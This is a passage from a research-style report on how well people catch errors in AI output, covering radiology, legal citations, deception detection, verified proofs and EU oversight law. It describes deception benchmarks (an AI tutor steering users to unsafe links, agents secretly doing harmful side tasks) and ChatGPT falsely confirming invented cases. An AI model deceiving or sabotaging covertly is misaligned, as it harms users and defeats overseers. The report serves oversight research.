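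- 63% to 80% of the time when its diagnosis was first in a list of five.

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. It plausibly helped more than the list did, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis resisted wrong ones about as well. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). The reasoning had no significant advantage on cases where all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong. GPT-4 gave only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, and not always on the same cases, so the list may look worse than it is.

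### Invented citations in court

An invented court case should be one of the easiest errors for a lawyer to catch, because searching a legal database will show that the case doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and cited cases that it had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and in June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

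Courts have since dealt with many similar filings, which show that professional training and the threat of punishment don't guarantee even a simple check. These cases can't be used to estimate how often lawyers miss invented citations, because nobody knows how many lawyers caught one before filing, or how many invented citations the courts missed.

### Whether expertise reduces over-reliance

The clearest comparison is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

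| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but even they got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

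*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Experts may also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an AI's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists.

Expertise therefore seems to reduce over-reliance without removing it. It probably helps most when an expert can recognise an error on sight, such as a diagnosis that doesn't fit the scan. It should help much less with a changed number or an invented citation, which even an expert has to look up. That may be why the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study missed so many planted errors.

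## Which high-stakes answers a fact-check resembles

Fact-checking experiments matter for safety only if their results carry over to answers with more at stake. The inference is roughly this: with the right help, people can catch many of the false sentences in a chatbot's answers, so with the right help they can also supervise AI in medicine, law, research and AI safety. It needs five premises about the high-stakes answer:

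1. It splits into claims that a person can check separately.
2. There is evidence about those claims that doesn't come from the AI.
3. The checker can understand the evidence.
4. If all the claims are correct, the answer as a whole is correct.
5. If the answer is wrong, somebody can later recognise that it was wrong.

If nobody can ever recognise the errors, researchers have no answer key.

The sentence about strawberries and vitamin C meets all five premises fairly well. The table rates five other kinds of answer. These ratings are rough judgements, and a particular answer could be easier or harder to check than its rating suggests.

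| Answer | Splits into claims | Independent evidence | Checker can understand it | Correct parts make a correct whole | Errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a court decision exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A drug dose for a particular patient | Mostly | Mostly | With training | Not always | Sometimes |
| The conclusion of a long research report | Partly | Mostly | With expertise | Often not | Slowly |
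| A policy recommendation | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Rarely |
| Whether an AI is acting deceptively | Hardly | Little | Unclear | No | Unreliably |

### From court decisions to deception

A lawyer can check whether a court decision exists by searching a legal database that the AI did not help write. The lawyers who filed invented cases skipped this check. Fact-checking experiments closely resemble this task, but they don't capture the problem of getting people to check at all.

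Checking a legal citation gets harder if the lawyer also asks whether the decision supports the client's argument. Someone then has to read the decision, find out whether a later court overruled it, and judge whether its facts are similar enough to the client's case, which good lawyers can disagree about. A single line in a legal filing can therefore require both an easy fact-check and a difficult judgment.

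Suppose a doctor asks an AI how much of an antibiotic to give an 80-year-old with weak kidneys. The AI gives the standard dose, the usual reduction for weak kidneys and the result of the patient's latest kidney test. The doctor can look up all three, and they are all right. But the patient also takes another medicine that interacts with the antibiotic, and the answer doesn't mention it. Checking every sentence won't reveal the omission, because no sentence is false. To find it, the doctor has to list everything about the patient that affects the dose. Even after treatment, the error may be hard to recognise, because a patient who gets worse might have done so anyway.

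Checking a research report also means checking how it combines evidence. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study judged reports sentence by sentence, but a report can describe every study accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines this problem for a future in which AI agents do most safety research. It gives the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is safe. Together they look like strong evidence, but all ten might depend on the same assumption about how AI models behave.

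Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten are misleading about once in ten million cases (0.2¹⁰). If the whole 20% comes from one shared assumption, all ten are misleading 20% of the time. A fact-checker who opened every paper would find nothing wrong with how the report describes them.

Researchers often correct such mistakes eventually. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Safety researchers may not have that long, because a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI is safe could release it before anyone finds the error.

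People can disagree about a policy recommendation even when they accept all the facts. If an AI recommends that a city make its buses free, a checker can look up the cost, the number of passengers and what happened in other cities, but not what will happen in this city or whether free buses are worth more than frequent ones. If the city takes the advice, it will never see what would have happened otherwise. A fact-check can still expose a recommendation that depends on a false figure, but it can't show that a recommendation is right.

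Detecting deception is the least like fact-checking, because it depends on why the AI wrote what it did, and no document records that. An AI can mislead with only true sentences, and a false sentence may be a mistake rather than deception.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they would need to test a method for detecting deception. The Google DeepMind researchers mean strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three difficulties in labelling examples:

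- The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably just reacting to the name.
- The model may be playing a part. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, and it is unclear whether that counts.
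- The prompt may have changed what the model believes. A statement that contradicts the model's earlier answer could then be honest.

One way to investigate is to change the situation and see how the dog responds. If it keeps whining at a clearly sceptical owner, it is probably following a habit. Researchers can run similar tests on a model, but a checker who has only a transcript can't. Smith and colleagues think labels based on a model's written reasoning are sound for current models, but doubt that such labels will be a complete solution for future ones.

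### Checks that come with a guarantee

A computer-checked proof avoids most of these problems. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and released it in November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for a person to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Human mathematical judgement mattered mainly for the statement, which experts had already examined to make sure it expressed the Riemann hypothesis.

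Hardly anyone needed to understand the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis to know that it was correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that separate machine checks of all 175,187 files finished without errors on 21 November. The next day, his readable guide to the proof was still a 265-page working draft that depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

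Logic also guarantees that a proof is correct if every step is correct. The antibiotic answer has no such guarantee, because nobody can write down in a formal language everything that makes a dose right for one patient. If somebody tried and left out the other medicine, the software would approve a proof that didn't show the dose was right for that patient.

Some weaker guarantees are possible when a person does the checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) derives a limit on how often a false claim passes the check. In its main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two places at once, and checks some of them at random.

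Let *d* be the chance that a check exposes a false claim if the organiser does it correctly, and *c* the chance that the organiser does it correctly. Then:

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − cd

chance that it passes *n* checks ≤ (1 − cd)ⁿ

Random checks find widespread errors more easily than a single serious one. Suppose the list has 100 requirements, the schedule breaks ten of them, and the organiser does 99% of checks correctly. Then *d* is 0.1, and 29 random checks bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, getting below 5% takes 302 random checks, so the organiser would do better to go through the whole list.

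More checks also create more chances to reject a good schedule. If every slip by the organiser led to a rejection, a schedule with no conflicts would pass all 29 checks only about 75% of the time.

The paper also compares several small checks with one big one. In an example about multiplying grids of numbers, five quick random tests would let through at most 3.3% of wrong answers, compared with 6.2% for a person who redid the whole calculation. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is and were not tested with people. If the full calculation were half as demanding as the paper assumes, the 6.2% would fall to 3.4%.

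The limit holds however cleverly the AI answers, because the organiser writes the list and chooses from it at random. A lawyer can likewise list the citations in a filing and check some at random. A reader of a research report can sample its sentences, but this gives no guarantee about the conclusion. For deception, nobody has a complete list of things to check. The theory doesn't cover policy recommendations because it applies only to statements that are definitely true or false.

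### One experiment across many tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether methods that work on factual questions also work on other kinds. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including factual searches, long texts, difficult exams and conversations with deceptive AIs. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and three to five people answered each one. 420 people passed the attention checks. Participants could use the web and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

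The researchers removed the short factual questions that were too easy for the AI. They used 40% of the rest to set their routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952. The table shows the share of questions each method got right, where "People" means a majority vote.

| Task | Questions | People | AI | Best routing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
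| Long texts | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Deception: Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Deception: Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Deception: SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
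| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Routing added 0.4 points, which is four questions, three of them factual searches and one graduate science. The gain on factual search alone was 1.6 points, the same as Jain and colleagues' first result, although three questions could easily be luck. Routing gained nothing on deception. The experiment was also too small to settle whether the overall gain is real, since the researchers estimated that it had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

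People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a router that found all of them would have scored only about 77.8%.

#### Why routing gained so little

The AI's confidence often failed to show where it was wrong. On the deception tasks, given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the AI was more confident in the right one only about half the time. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting the AI's confidence, and none did noticeably better than chance.

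The same measure was much higher, at 81%, on a set of 191 questions from all the tasks. Some of that increase could come from the AI being less sure about hard kinds of question than easy ones. A router used within one kind of task has to separate wrong answers from right ones within that task.

People also did worse relative to the AI than in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where the majority vote beat the AI by almost 11 points on the sentences the AI was least sure about. Here, people scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7% on the 122 test questions with the lowest AI confidence for their task, so sending all of those questions to people would have made the results slightly worse. Factual search was again an exception, with people right on nine of 20 of these low-confidence questions and the AI on six.

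#### Two kinds of help

Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the low-confidence questions. In one version, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance.

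The researchers call this over-reliance, although people did no worse when the AI was wrong than they had without help. However, they tended to stick with the AI's first suggestion even when the second was correct.

In the other version, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. Fifty-nine people answered the ones the AI was unsure about, and the AI combined all the responses into a final answer. The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly.

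| Task | Questions | People without help | Task split into parts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception (all three sets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Splitting the task into parts seems to have helped people on factual search, where they answered almost half of the parts and, together with the AI, did better than either people or the AI alone. The improvement on long texts probably came from the AI, because people answered only 0.5% of the parts there.

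Splitting the task led to wrong answers on every deception question. The AI divided up the topic of each conversation instead of the question about it. If the conversation was about gardening, the parts were about gardening, and nobody had to consider whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. This was a failure of one way of splitting tasks, and better instructions might fix it. But it shows that a method can work for checking facts and still fail to address the question in a different task.

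The AI alone got 14 of these 17 questions right (82%), compared with 73% of all the deception questions, even though these 17 were among the ones it was least sure about.

#### How good was the deception test?

In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, a dishonest AI defended wrong answers. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent did an ordinary job while secretly trying to carry out a harmful one. People read transcripts and decided whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious.

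About two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would have scored about 66%. The majority vote across the three sets was also about 66%. On SHADE-Arena, both people and the AI did worse than this simple rule.

Part of the problem may be the answer key, which for SHADE-Arena counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent had completed the harmful task. A checker who noticed a failed attempt would get no credit. In all three sets, the deceptive AIs were also following instructions to deceive, so it isn't clear how well the results apply to an AI that deceives for its own reasons.

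In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation, such as an AI steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as disguised links. Routing by type of threat might therefore work, even though routing by confidence failed. The researchers found this pattern after seeing the answers, so it needs a test on new transcripts. They also used only one AI model and no subject experts, who might have added much more on the science questions.

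### A first step, or the easy part?

Supporters of fact-checking experiments can argue that researchers should first show that an oversight method works on factual questions, because those have known answers. If people accept an AI's wrong explanation about Neptune's moons, there is little reason to expect them to reject a wrong explanation about something harder to check.

The opposing view is that oversight becomes hard when there is no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI.

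They give several reasons why people may find an AI's mistakes on such tasks harder to spot than a human researcher's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI can also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. An AI doing research might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would warn the model being tested.

Splitting the task up doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty. For example, one part of a safety assessment might be deciding how relevant an experiment on a small, specially trained model is to a much larger one, and experts can disagree about that too. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is true of safety research.

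The two positions overlap, because Bowkis and colleagues also want practice tasks with known answers. They suggest judgements that are easy for experts but hard for other people, which is the idea behind sandwiching. They also suggest research projects that finished after the AI's training cutoff, so that researchers know the outcomes but the AI wasn't trained on them.

"Necessary first step" still seems too strong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people were 17 points behind the AI on factual search but slightly ahead on Hidden Agenda. A method that makes good use of people's ability to spot manipulation might not improve fact-checking, so researchers who tested it only on facts would reject it. The results from splitting tasks suggest that success on facts isn't enough either.

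Dropping one premise at a time may be more useful. Researchers could keep the sources and the answer key but ask people to judge a report's conclusion instead of its sentences. If a method then stopped working, the researchers would have a better idea why.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act already contains a rule about human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

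- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 doesn't set a maximum false-accept rate or any other performance standard for overseers. Overseers could still miss most errors even if a provider supplied clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much overseers must understand.

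The rule about automation bias may not achieve much by itself. In the Pakistani trial, doctors were trained to judge AI output, but those given faulty advice still did worse than the others. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. An overseer who has thirty seconds for each case will probably miss errors, however good the warning is.

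Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them independently accepted 60% of wrong matches, both would accept only 36%. Requiring agreement therefore reduces wrong acceptances even at an error rate where a majority vote would increase them, although it also rejects more correct matches. EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that the rule would be disproportionate.

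None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.
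- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could buy a dosing system that first went on sale in July 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as its design didn't change significantly. The EU's separate rules on medical devices could still cover it.
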